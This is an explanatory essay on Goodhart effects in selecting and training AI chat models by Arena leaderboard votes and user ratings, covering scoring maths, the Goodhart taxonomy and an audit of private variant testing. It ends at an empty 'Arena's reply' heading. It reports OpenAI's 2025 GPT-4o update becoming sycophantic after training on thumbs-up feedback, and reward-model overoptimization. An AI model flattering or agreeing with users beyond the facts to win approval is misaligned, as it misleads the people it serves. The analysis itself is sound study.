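# Goodhart effects when AI models are selected by leaderboard votes and user approval

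## How votes and user ratings decide which model is released

Companies that build AI chat models usually have several versions of a model to choose from before a release, trained with different data and settings. They choose partly by tests with right answers, such as mathematics or programming problems, and partly by what people like. To find out what people like, they enter models on public leaderboards, where visitors vote between competing answers, and track how users rate and use a new version inside the product. Some also train their models on these reactions.

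Users can approve of an answer that has little real value to them. A reader can quickly tell which of two answers she prefers, but she may not know which one has the correct arithmetic. According to Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy, a measure used as a proxy for a goal tends to stop tracking that goal once people optimise for the measure. Failures of this kind are called Goodhart effects. Which ones occur in AI development depends on how people vote, how the votes are turned into a score, and how the developer uses the score.

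### Battles on Arena

The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which LMSYS, a group of university researchers, opened as Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. It was later renamed LMArena, became a company in 2025, and shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026 (Arena, 2026). The founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. *$100M in eight months*, by Arena's chief executive (Angelopoulos, June 2026), reported more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and over 10 million visitors a month. The text leaderboard is the oldest, and Arena now runs separate ones for images, video, web development and multi-step tasks.

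Visitors to Arena vote in "battles" between two models. The visitor types a prompt of their own, and Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side with the names hidden. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models until they have a preference, then picks a winner or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Arena reveals the names only after the vote. Visitors can also compare models whose names they know, but Arena excludes those votes from the rankings, according to its *FAQ*.

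Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because they saw no way to hold thousands of strangers to one marking scheme, and people can pick the better of two answers without one. But a vote doesn't record the voter's reason, so a vote for an answer because it is correct looks the same in the data as a vote for an answer because it is nicely laid out. Conversations in the 2024 data averaged only 1.3 turns, so most votes rest on a single exchange. Still, Chiang and colleagues report good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of expert raters, which is evidence that the votes tracked quality fairly well at the time.

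Visitors also vote on unreleased model variants, which developers enter in battles under codenames. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5 as "summit", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Arena says the purpose is to help companies find the best of many variations. If a variant meets the company's release criteria and Arena's policy, its score goes on the public leaderboard under the model's official name. By April 2025, Arena had tested about 400 public models and run more than 300 of these pre-release tests.

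### From votes to a score

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each model *m* a strength ξ and takes the chance of a win to depend only on the difference between two strengths:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_{m'}-\xi_m}}$$

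The strengths come from a logistic regression described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* Each battle is one row of data, with +1 in the left-hand model's column, −1 in the right-hand model's, and zeros elsewhere. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded outcomes most probable. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models that have never met can still be compared through shared opponents. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, so the regression gives less weight to battles between those pairs.

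Until late 2023, Arena used Elo, the chess rating system, in which recent games move a rating more than old ones, which suits players who improve. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) says the site switched because most language models stay fixed once their developer has finished them and Arena has the whole record of battles, so the order of the games carries no information. It also says that a tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

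Arena still prints its scores on the chess scale. On that scale, with *R* for a model's Arena score, the formula becomes

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{m'}-R_m)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead has a 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, chance of winning, so it loses about one battle in three, leaving ties aside. A 400-point lead raises the chance of winning to 91%. In December 2023, the leaderboard rated Claude Instant at 1108 and the open model Tulu 2 at 1105, a three-point lead that predicts a win rate of 50.4%.

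A 100-point lead on Arena almost certainly means an expected win rate of 64%. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, say that Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1000, but they don't mention base 10, and without it the win rate would be only 56%. However, the code from Arena's own notebook, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces for the older Elo ratings, uses base 10 and a scale of 400, and LMSYS found that the old and new methods gave very similar ratings.

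A score based on a finite number of votes includes some random error, called vote noise. For a model that wins about half its battles against opponents of known strength, the standard error is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. The 95% margin is therefore about 22 points either way with 1,000 votes, and about 8 with 8,000, the average per model in the 2024 data. Arena publishes a confidence interval beside every score. Since November 2025 it has also published a "rank spread", which is the best and worst ranks a model could hold given all models' intervals.

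Collecting more votes does not correct voter bias. If voters generally favour long answers regardless of content, ten million more votes will only measure that preference more precisely. The confidence interval will narrow around a biased score, and the leaderboard will not show how large the bias is.

### Approval signals inside a product

Once a model is in a product, its developer can learn what people like from its own users instead of a public website. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company does this. After a candidate version of a ChatGPT model passes earlier checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the candidate while the others keep the current version. It then compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers to the same prompt, and patterns of use.

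A side-by-side choice between two answers is close to an Arena vote. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer without a comparison, and it comes only from users who bother to click. OpenAI considers the thumbs-down quite informative, since it usually means something went wrong. Usage data doesn't include users' opinions. People may use a model more because it gets their work done, because they enjoy its company, or because its first answer failed and they had to ask again.

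An A/B test with a random split is a good way to find out whether a new version caused a change in usage or in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but these signals still measure only use and approval. In some ways they are better than leaderboard votes, because users bring their real work to a product and may stay with it for months. However, the company owns the data, and outsiders know mostly what it has chosen to publish.

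### Choosing a model and changing a model

Developers use votes and ratings in two ways. A developer may have ten finished variants and release the one with the best numbers. This is selection, and it leaves each variant unchanged. Or the developer may use the numbers to alter a model so that it scores higher, which is intervention. The distinction is central to the taxonomy of Goodhart effects in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), because some failures need only selection, while others arise when someone changes the system.

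In the spring of 2025, OpenAI used user approval both to train a model (intervention) and to decide whether to release it (selection). OpenAI's training includes a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. For an April update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It then ran an A/B test of the updated model, and test users' positive reactions counted toward the decision to launch it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users more than the facts or their interests supported. Because user feedback influenced both the training and the launch decision, it is hard to tell which use did the damage.

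*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. This is an example of selection, since Meta tested many variants and published one. The research was led from Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. The group also ran an intervention in which they trained models on a fixed budget with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the gain on other tasks was limited.

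Selection by votes can only pick from the variants that already exist, so if none of ten variants flatters its users, the selected model will not either. Training, by contrast, may produce behaviour that no earlier version showed.

The line between choosing among existing models and producing new ones blurs when a developer repeats the process. Suppose it picks the top variant of ten, trains ten new ones from it, and picks again. Each round is selection, but after a few rounds the pool contains models unlike any of the first ten. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as a similar case, where each generation descends from the candidates selected before it.

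### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary management that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Singh and colleagues use Goodhart's wording as an epigraph and the popular version as their statement of Goodhart's law.

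Goodhart's original wording and the popular version of his law are not quite equivalent. Goodhart wrote that a relationship observed before anyone tried to exploit it tends to break down once they do. The popular version sounds as if a measure fails as soon as someone adopts it as a target. The original is more useful for leaderboards because it leads readers to ask which relationship was observed, over what range of models, and how hard developers have since tried to exploit it.

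Manheim and Garrabrant formalise this with two functions of a system's state *s*, which here is a candidate model. The goal *G(s)* is how good the state is by the chooser's standards, and the proxy *M(s)* is what the chooser can measure instead. Because the chooser cannot observe *G*, they accept states where *M* is above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising in this way breaks down the statistical relationship between *G* and *M*. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

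For chat models, the proxy is a vote count, a rating or an Arena score, and the goal is the model's real value to its users. Defining the goal this way is partly a stipulation, since companies also want revenue and good press, and a high leaderboard rank can bring both even if users gain nothing. But value to users is the right goal for this question, and it is the one developers generally say they have.

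Neither wording of the law implies that the goal must suffer. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of several variants may well get a better model than by choosing at random, but with a smaller improvement than the score suggests. Whether *G* merely lags behind *M* or falls depends on the type of effect and how strong the optimisation is.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is the distance between the outcome of selection or training and the outcome of an unselected draw. For picking the best of *N* candidates, this distance has an exact formula that takes a few lines to derive.

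Assume that the scores of the *N* variants are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Describe each score by its percentile *u*, running from 0 to 1. For a variant drawn at random every *u* is equally likely, so the probability density is 1 throughout. The best of *N* lies below *u* only if all *N* do, which has probability *u* to the power *N*; its density is therefore *N* times *u* to the power *N* − 1. The standard distance between two such distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio of the densities, taken over the outcomes that selection produces:

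$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\,\ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du \;=\; \ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The pressure is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For Meta's 27 variants, the pressure is ln 27 − 26/27, or 3.30 − 0.96, which is about 2.3 nats.

| Variants tested | Pressure in nats | Average percentile of the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
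| 2 | 0.19 | 67 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91 |
| 27 | 2.33 | 96 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9 |

The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, so the result doesn't measure the winner's lead in points. Twenty-seven nearly identical variants give the same 2.3 nats as twenty-seven very different ones, even though the winner's lead is small and mostly luck when the variants are nearly identical and may be large and mostly real when they are very different. The figure for Meta is also an upper limit for 27 independent variants, which the company would have reached only by releasing the top scorer without considering anything else. Singh and colleagues could see the variants in battles but had no access to their final scores.

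Selection pressure grows slowly, with the logarithm of *N*. Reaching 10 nats this way would take about 60,000 variants, more than any developer will build. Reinforcement learning changes a model through many small updates, so it can add nats without multiplying the number of candidates. Researchers can measure its effect with the same divergence, but they compute it over a model's answers before and after training, whereas the 2.3 nats above refer to a pool of whole models. The two figures should not be compared without a conversion.

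## The four types of Goodhart effect and how to tell them apart

Two developers can optimise equally hard for votes and go wrong in different ways. One releases a variant that got lucky votes, while the other trains its model to write long answers that voters like but users don't need.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted Goodhart effects into four types in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a LessWrong forum post. His later paper with David Manheim keeps the four types, adds subtypes, and gives most of them a small mathematical model. In the post, Garrabrant explains each type with basketball, using height as an easily measured proxy for playing ability.

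### The regressional type

A chooser who selects for a high proxy value also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as

$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is a normally distributed error. A candidate with a very high *M* probably has a high *G*, but it probably also had a favourable error, so its true value is predictably lower than its score. In basketball, height really does help. But a scout who recruits a random seven-footer will probably not get a player as good as the best in the world, who in Garrabrant's example is only 6′3″.

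Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the shortfall. If *G* and the noise are independent and normal, and the noise averages zero, then

$$E[G \mid M=m] = \mu + (m-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

where *μ* is the average value of *G* over all candidates. Suppose real value and error vary equally. The fraction is then one half, so a variant that scores 20 points above average is worth, on average, only 10 points more than the average variant. The fraction is the same for every score, which means that a higher score always goes with a higher expected value. Garrabrant calls this type "by far the most benign" of the four. That depends on well-behaved noise, since *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a heavier tail than the goal,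 a higher score can go with a lower value among the top scorers.

A chooser who knows the two variances can apply the formula to every score and avoid the disappointment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that this Bayesian correction doesn't necessarily improve the choice, because it adds no information about the candidates. It can help when the errors follow a known pattern. In their example, true values have a standard deviation of 1 and every measurement is off by exactly 10, up or down at random. A naive chooser would pick candidates whose scores were 10 too high. A Bayesian can tell from each score whether it is too high or too low, and so can remove nearly all the noise.

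The "noise" in this model can include voter bias as well as vote noise. If voters favour long answers and the variants differ in length, length raises the scores of the longer ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call such a factor an "ignored additional cause", meaning that the proxy depends on both the goal and some *X* that the chooser has overlooked. They count the result as a worse regressional effect, as long as nobody alters the candidates and *X* is distributed like ordinary error.

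### The extremal type

At extreme values of the proxy, conditions may be very different from those in which people observed its link to the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs. A basketball scout who extrapolated from the link between height and skill in ordinary players would have wrongly expected him to be a superb player.

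Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. In "model insufficiency", the chooser has learned an approximation that works over the range observed so far, and selection moves the candidates out of that range. In an invented example, an answer of *x* hundred words has a real value of *x* − *x*²/20. A developer who has only seen answers of up to 200 words might use length, *x*, as the proxy. At 200 words the proxy is 2 and the real value is 1.8. At 1,000 words the proxy is 10 and the real value is 5, its peak. At 2,000 words the proxy is 20 and the real value is 0. The error comes entirely from approximating a curve with a straight line, since the example has no randomness and the curve never changes.

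The other way is a "change in regime", where a different relationship takes over above some proxy value *a*:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Wadlow fits here too, since his growth came from a pituitary disorder rather than the usual causes of height. No amount of data from below the threshold would reveal this kind of change.

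Garrabrant shows that selection alone can produce an extremal effect. Suppose *M* and *G* are positively correlated and normally distributed, but only candidates with *M*² + *G*² < *r*² can exist. Among a few candidates, the one with the highest *M* will tend to have a high *G* as well. As the number of candidates grows without limit, the winner approaches the point *M* = *r*, where *G* must be zero. Without the boundary, only the regressional shortfall remains.

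### The causal type

In causal Goodhart, someone sees that a proxy and a goal are correlated and raises the proxy, but the goal doesn't rise because the proxy was not a cause of it. In Garrabrant's example, a person who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. Height is the goal here and skill is the proxy. If skill is the goal and height is the proxy, as before, a coach would make the same mistake by putting his players in thick-soled shoes. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

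Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish causal Goodhart effects by where the person intervenes. A teacher might train general test-taking skill, which is a shared cause of pupils' scores on two different tests. Both scores may rise, but afterwards one is a poorer guide to the other. Someone might also change an intermediate step between the goal and the proxy, which raises the proxy but not the goal. In "metric manipulation", the person sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes the grades and the pupils learn nothing more. Training a chat model can come close to metric manipulation if it adds whatever voters reward without changing the substance of the answers.

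A person can cause such an effect even if they understand the situation perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a builder who uses wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. The measurements may be exact, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind.

### The adversarial type

When people use a measure to make decisions, others have a reason to influence it. In Garrabrant's example, aspiring professional basketball players may lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant use "regulator" for the party who chooses by the measure and "agent" for the party who responds with a goal of its own.

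Sometimes the agent has its own goal from the start and uses the regulator's measure to reach it. Manheim and Garrabrant name this subtype after Campbell's law, the observation that the use of a social indicator for decisions invites people to corrupt it. With *R* for the regulator and *A* for the agent, their model is

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

The agent knows that the regulator's measure contains an error *X*. Before the regulator chooses, the agent selects candidates with a high *M*_A, the product of *G*_A and *X*. If *X* averages zero, *M*_A and *G*_A are uncorrelated over the full set of candidates, but a high *M*_A means that *G*_A and *X* are both positive or both negative. The regulator then selects for *G*_R + *X*, which favours a positive *X*. Most of the candidates it picks therefore have a positive *G*_A, so the regulator unintentionally serves the agent's goal.

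In the cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward, which changes the agent's goal from *G*_A to *G*_A + *M*_R. The name comes from a possibly legendary story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill them for the money. The authorities had not considered breeding as a cause of dead cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant also allow for a "non-causal" cobra effect, in which the rewarded agent changes nothing and only selects harder for the measure. Both versions can occur on leaderboards, because a high rank is itself a reward.

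### Selection, intervention and a second agent

Regressional and extremal effects can occur even when a developer only picks among finished variants. A causal effect requires someone to change a candidate or its surroundings. An adversarial effect requires a second agent with its own goal, who acts by selecting, intervening, or both.

Garrabrant illustrates this with a case much like a leaderboard. Someone compares algorithms on some test inputs and keeps the one that does best, hoping it will also do well on other inputs. He writes that choosing an algorithm doesn't change how it performs, so "you don't have to worry about Causal Goodhart". The winner's test score can still be misleading because luck inflates the best of many scores, which is a regressional effect.

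The claim holds for a single choice from a fixed pool of candidates that weren't built with the test in mind. If a team has trained ten variants on votes, any causal effect occurred during training, and picking the top scorer passes it on to users. Repeated rounds of picking and retraining also break the assumption of a fixed pool, because the test results then shape the candidates. The claim also assumes that the choice doesn't change the world outside the test. That is a safe assumption for a sorting algorithm, but people who use a chat model every day may come to want different things from it.

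Manheim argues in a later post, *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, that selection and control (steering a system as it runs) lie on something of a continuum. Reinforcement learning, for example, selects among a model's answers but intervenes on the model itself.

### Four questions to put to a case

The definitions give four checks that a developer, and sometimes an outsider, can make when a model's score is higher than its real value justifies.

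1. Does the gap shrink on fresh votes? Leave the model unchanged, collect new votes, and compare the new score with the one that won it the release. Any part of the lead that disappears was vote noise, and the effect was to that extent regressional. Garrabrant recommends the same procedure in general terms: choose with one proxy, then estimate the value with another whose errors are independent. New voters with the same tastes as the old ones don't supply independent errors, so voter bias will survive this check.

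2. Does the gap vanish if candidates are sampled and not altered? Garrabrant treats this as the distinguishing mark of a causal effect. The developer compares the altered model with unaltered models that reached the same score. If the unaltered ones are worth more to users, the alteration raised the score without the value that normally comes with it.

3. Does the gap appear only at high proxy values? This takes a costlier measure of the goal, such as expert grading, for models with low, middling and high scores. A shortfall that is the same fraction of the lead at every level is what the regressional formula predicts. An extremal effect leaves the relationship intact up to some score, after which value lags further behind or falls.

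4. Does someone act on knowledge of the measure? The thing to find out is who knew how the score worked, what they stood to gain, and whether they would have behaved the same way under a different measure. If they would not, the effect is adversarial, whatever its statistical form.

Gao and colleagues used reasoning similar to the third question. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised answers against the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. Under the normal model of noise it should have kept rising, so either the noise was different or another type of Goodhart effect was present. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, because the optimised answers had moved away from those the smaller models were trained on.

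A fall in quality at high scores is weaker evidence of an extremal effect when someone has altered the candidates. Manheim and Garrabrant say that extreme interventions can also do less good than moderate ones under a causal effect. Suppose a developer tunes a model on user ratings and gains 40 points on a leaderboard. On fresh votes the gain is 30, so 10 points were luck. Expert grades for versions saved during the tuning rose with the score and then dropped. This could mean that the model has entered a range where users' approval no longer tracks quality, or that the tuning was adding something voters like and experts don't. Unaltered models with the same score can help separate the two explanations. If their expert grades are high, the score was still a good guide at that level and the tuning caused the drop.

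Telling the types apart matters because their remedies differ. A second round of votes corrects a score inflated by chance but does not fix padded answers. For extremal effects, Garrabrant suggests limiting how hard one optimizes the proxy; for causal effects, choosing among candidates without altering them; and for adversarial effects, keeping the measure secret, which a public leaderboard can do only in part.

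### Whose goal counts

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes grades. The effect is causal if the teacher is the regulator, the person whose goal the grades are supposed to serve. They add in a footnote that the case is different if the teacher is an agent. If her school judges her by those grades, she is gaming the school's measure, and the effect is adversarial.

Private testing on Arena, where a developer enters many variants in battles and releases the top scorer, can likewise be seen from two sides. The developer wants a good model and has altered nothing, so from its side the effect is regressional, because luck makes the winner look somewhat better than it is. Arena wants a ranking that reflects how good the models are. From its side the effect is adversarial, because the developer is a second agent that wants a high rank and distorts the ranking by publishing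 the luckiest of many entries. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this, since an agent can cause an adversarial effect just by making the ever-present regressional effect worse.

Whether the inflation counts as adversarial depends on what the developer knew and wanted. A company that would have run the same tests if Arena published no ranking inflates its score by as many points as one that wants the top spot. Outsiders may be able to count the variants a company tested, but they can seldom establish its motive.

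Whether a Goodhart effect has occurred can depend on whose goal is used. If a company knowingly makes its model somewhat less valuable to users in order to rank higher, it has achieved its own goal, so there is no Goodhart effect from its point of view, but there is one for its users because the votes no longer track what they were supposed to track.

### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's post, argues that the regressional type doesn't belong under Goodhart's law. Suppose taller players are better on average, even among the very tallest. Choosing by height alone will miss the best player, but height was already an imperfect measure, and using it to choose players doesn't make it worse. The response would reserve the term for failures that go beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect proxy.

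The normal model partly supports this objection. When real value and noise vary equally, the correlation between score and value is 0.71 over all candidates but only 0.38 among the top tenth by score. So the score is a much poorer guide to value within the selected group, though each extra point still predicts half a point of value, as it does over all candidates. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship, which fits the fall in correlation but not the unchanged slope. The objection therefore seems right about the wording, but a developer still has to correct the winner's score.

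The same response criticizes "adversarial" as too broad and as defined by agents while the other types are defined by statistics, which makes it hard to show that the types are separate and cover every case. Its author came to accept the mixed definitions as probably the best available, but still wanted finer divisions. For example, it may matter whether an agent deceives the person who rewards it or merely exploits a badly designed reward. Manheim answered that he and Garrabrant had presented the adversarial type as less clear than the others, and that in his later work every failure with several agents turned out to be a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, a case can be both adversarial and regressional, because "adversarial" identifies who caused the failure and the other labels describe how it happened.

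The other types are harder to separate. Gao and colleagues illustrate two of them with answer length. In their extremal example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, but extra length stops helping beyond that range. In their causal example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model learns to favour length, and selecting by its scores then gives longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call this example causal, because nobody has intervened. They list an overlooked shared cause among the sources of regressional and extremal effects. Gao and colleagues treat the causal type as a generalisation of the regressional one and expect the two to look alike in their data. If they are right, a plot of value against score can't separate the two, and telling them apart requires comparing altered candidates with unaltered ones.

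The list may also be incomplete. Demski and Garrabrant consider a system that makes people easier to satisfy by changing what they value. They say this might be extremal, causal, or a fifth type.

According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Manheim and Garrabrant separated the cases but did not fully formalise the problem. The paper classifies effects by strength instead of cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, uses Goodhart's law and the four types to compare failures, without claiming that the failures share a single cause.

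### A rival typology

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz sorts failures by the mistake the chooser made. The scheme, which Mateusz credits to a colleague, describes a causal chain in which an intervention affects a target and the target affects a measure. The chooser can be wrong about the structure of the chain, the function that links one variable to the next, or the randomness in it. A developer has the structure wrong if they think length makes answers better when informativeness causes both length and quality. They have the function wrong if they know that length helps but not that it stops helping at 500 words. They have the randomness wrong if they expect bad answers to be mildly bad when a few are disastrous.

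Garrabrant's types fit this scheme imperfectly. Mateusz treats causal effects as errors of structure, extremal effects as a special case of errors of function, and adversarial effects as cases where the environment has changed since the chooser learned about it. Regressional effects occur when the intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the target. This describes voter bias well, since a longer answer wins votes whether or not it is better, but it describes vote noise poorly, because chance variation in a finite number of votes doesn't depend on anything the developer did to the model.

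The two schemes also disagree about whether a Goodhart effect requires a mistake. Mateusz holds that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding the causal relationships, and counts something as a failure only if the chooser would have acted differently knowing the facts. Manheim and Garrabrant require only that the relationship between proxy and goal breaks down, and the windmill builder can break it with full knowledge. A company that deliberately trains for leaderboard rank at its users' expense has caused a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition if its goal was value to users, but it has not failed by Mateusz's definition if it would do the same again.

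The rival scheme is more informative about when a proxy went wrong. It separates relationships between a proxy and its goal that the chooser misunderstood from the start, those that changed before the chooser acted, and those that the chooser's action broke. A developer whose model wins votes but disappoints users could face any of these. Voters may always have preferred the wrong answers, the product's users may differ from the voters, or training on the votes may have broken a link between votes and user satisfaction that used to hold.

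## Regressional effects: winners chosen partly by chance among many variants

A developer who tests many variants and releases the one with the highest Arena score will usually publish a score that is too high. The top scorer tends to be both good and lucky, and the luck won't carry over to new votes. Statisticians call this regressional effect the winner's curse, and its size is fairly simple to calculate.

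### Why the top score is too high

A variant's long-run score is the score it would reach with unlimited votes. Vote noise averages zero for a variant picked without looking at the scores, but not for the winner.

The variant with the highest long-run score has a measured score that is right on average, because luck in the votes doesn't affect which variant that is. The winner's measured score is at least as high as that variant's, but its long-run score is no higher. So the winner's measured score is on average above its long-run score whenever luck can affect which variant wins. This holds however the errors are distributed, as long as they average zero.

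The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when a developer submits *N* copies of the same model, because every difference between their scores is then luck. If the errors are normal and independent, the top copy's score will on average exceed the copies' true score by the standard error times a constant that depends only on *N*. The constant is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With 3,000 votes per copy, the standard error is 347/√3000, or 6.3 points, so the best of 50 copies will on average score about 2.25 × 6.3 = 14 points too high.

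| Identical copies tested | Excess with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes | With 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Halving the excess takes four times as many votes. The excess grows slowly as copies are added, with 50 copies giving only about one and a half times the excess of ten.

### Shrinking the winner's score

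Real variants differ from each other. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose long-run scores have a standard deviation *σ* of 15 points around the family's average, and each gets 3,000 votes, with a standard error *s* of 6.3. The variances add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(15² + 6.3²), or 16.3. With *c* for the constant that goes with *N*, the winner's expected lead over the family average splits into two parts:

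$$c\,\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2} \;=\; \underbrace{c\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}}_{\text{lasting}} \;+\; \underbrace{c\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}}_{\text{luck}}$$

The winner measures about 33 points above the average, of which about 28 are real and 5 are luck. Among 27 identical copies, the winner would have measured 13 points above the average, all from luck. Luck adds less when the variants differ because their real differences mostly determine which one wins.

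A developer can correct for this by multiplying the winner's measured lead over its family's average by *σ*²/(*σ*² + *s*²), here 0.85. This is the regressional formula from the previous section. Statisticians call the procedure shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the average. The correction doesn't depend on the number of variants. A variant that measures 33 points above its family's average has an expected long-run lead of 28 whether the developer tested 27 variants or only that one. Testing more variants only makes a score that high more likely to occur.

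A developer who holds all 27 scores can estimate the spread *σ* by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance, but an outsider who sees only the winner can't.

Shrinkage can also change which variant looks best if the variants have unequal numbers of votes. Suppose one variant scores 30 points above average on 1,000 votes and another scores 26 points above on 8,000. Shrinkage reduces the first to about 20 and the second only to 24, so the developer should release the second.

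### The audit of private testing

Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much of this happens on Arena. Their audit combined records of about 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena appears to remove private tests from the data it releases, so they also used a script to collect 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. The script asked both models who they were, which also kept it from affecting the rankings because Arena discards votes in battles where a model reveals its identity. As a further precaution, the script then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

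The researchers attributed a hidden model to a company when its responses consistently named that company as its maker. They assigned 64 private models to ten providers this way and could not place another 14. Meta had 27 of the variants, Google had ten and Amazon had seven, while no academic lab had any. A smaller collection from Arena's vision leaderboard added 16 for Meta, bringing its total to 43.

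These counts are approximate because the models' answers about their origin are sometimes wrong or vague. The three months also included the run-up to Llama 4, so companies that weren't preparing a launch then may look more restrained than they usually are.

Without the private scores, the audit couldn't show how much companies gained, so the group also used a simulation and two live tests.

### The simulation

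The simulated family of variants has an average Arena score of 1200. For each number of variants up to 50, the simulation generates battles, fits the Bradley-Terry model, and records the highest score. Even in the revised version of the paper, Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains, with about 100 points for ten variants in the summary of findings but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text.

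Both figures are possible, but the spread of scores would have to differ greatly between the two families of variants. Using the constants above, a 100-point gain from ten variants requires measured scores with a standard deviation of 65 points, and a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires about 27. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck would account for only about 1 point of the 100 or 3 of the 50, and the rest would come from real differences in how much voters like the variants.

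The paper's proof has the same limitation. If *F* is the distribution function of a single measured score, the average top score of *N* independent variants exceeds the average single score by the integral of *F* − *F*ᴺ, which is positive. This correctly shows that the best of *N* outscores a typical variant, but not how wrong the best variant's score is. In the example with 27 variants, the best variant's score is 33 points above a typical variant's and is wrong by 5 points.

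A second simulation compares two model families. Family A is weaker on average, but its developer tests many variants and publishes the best, while family B's developer submits only one. Family A ranks higher. Singh and colleagues regard this as a distortion, and it is unfair if only one developer knew that private testing was possible. But if A's chosen variant really is better than the one B released, the ranking is correct about the two models that people can use.

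### Two live tests

In March 2025 the group entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 (±21/22) and the other 1069 (±19/23), and four other models ranked between them. The numbers in parentheses are the distances from each score to the ends of its confidence interval.

Chance can easily explain the 17-point gap. If the intervals that Arena prints beside its scores are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical copies of a model will differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. The test is therefore a fair demonstration that luck alone can move a model several places, but it isn't evidence of any error beyond what those intervals already cover.

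The other test used two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists by Cohere's internal measures and each slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 (±29/25) and 1059 (±18/23), with nine models between them. Equally good models would differ this much only about 3% of the time, so some of the 38-point gap is probably real. If the long-run scores of such variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, the estimated real difference after shrinkage is about 23 points. But Singh and colleagues describe these scores as the "extreme ends" of what the two models obtained, so they may have chosen these figures for being far apart.

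### Arena's reply

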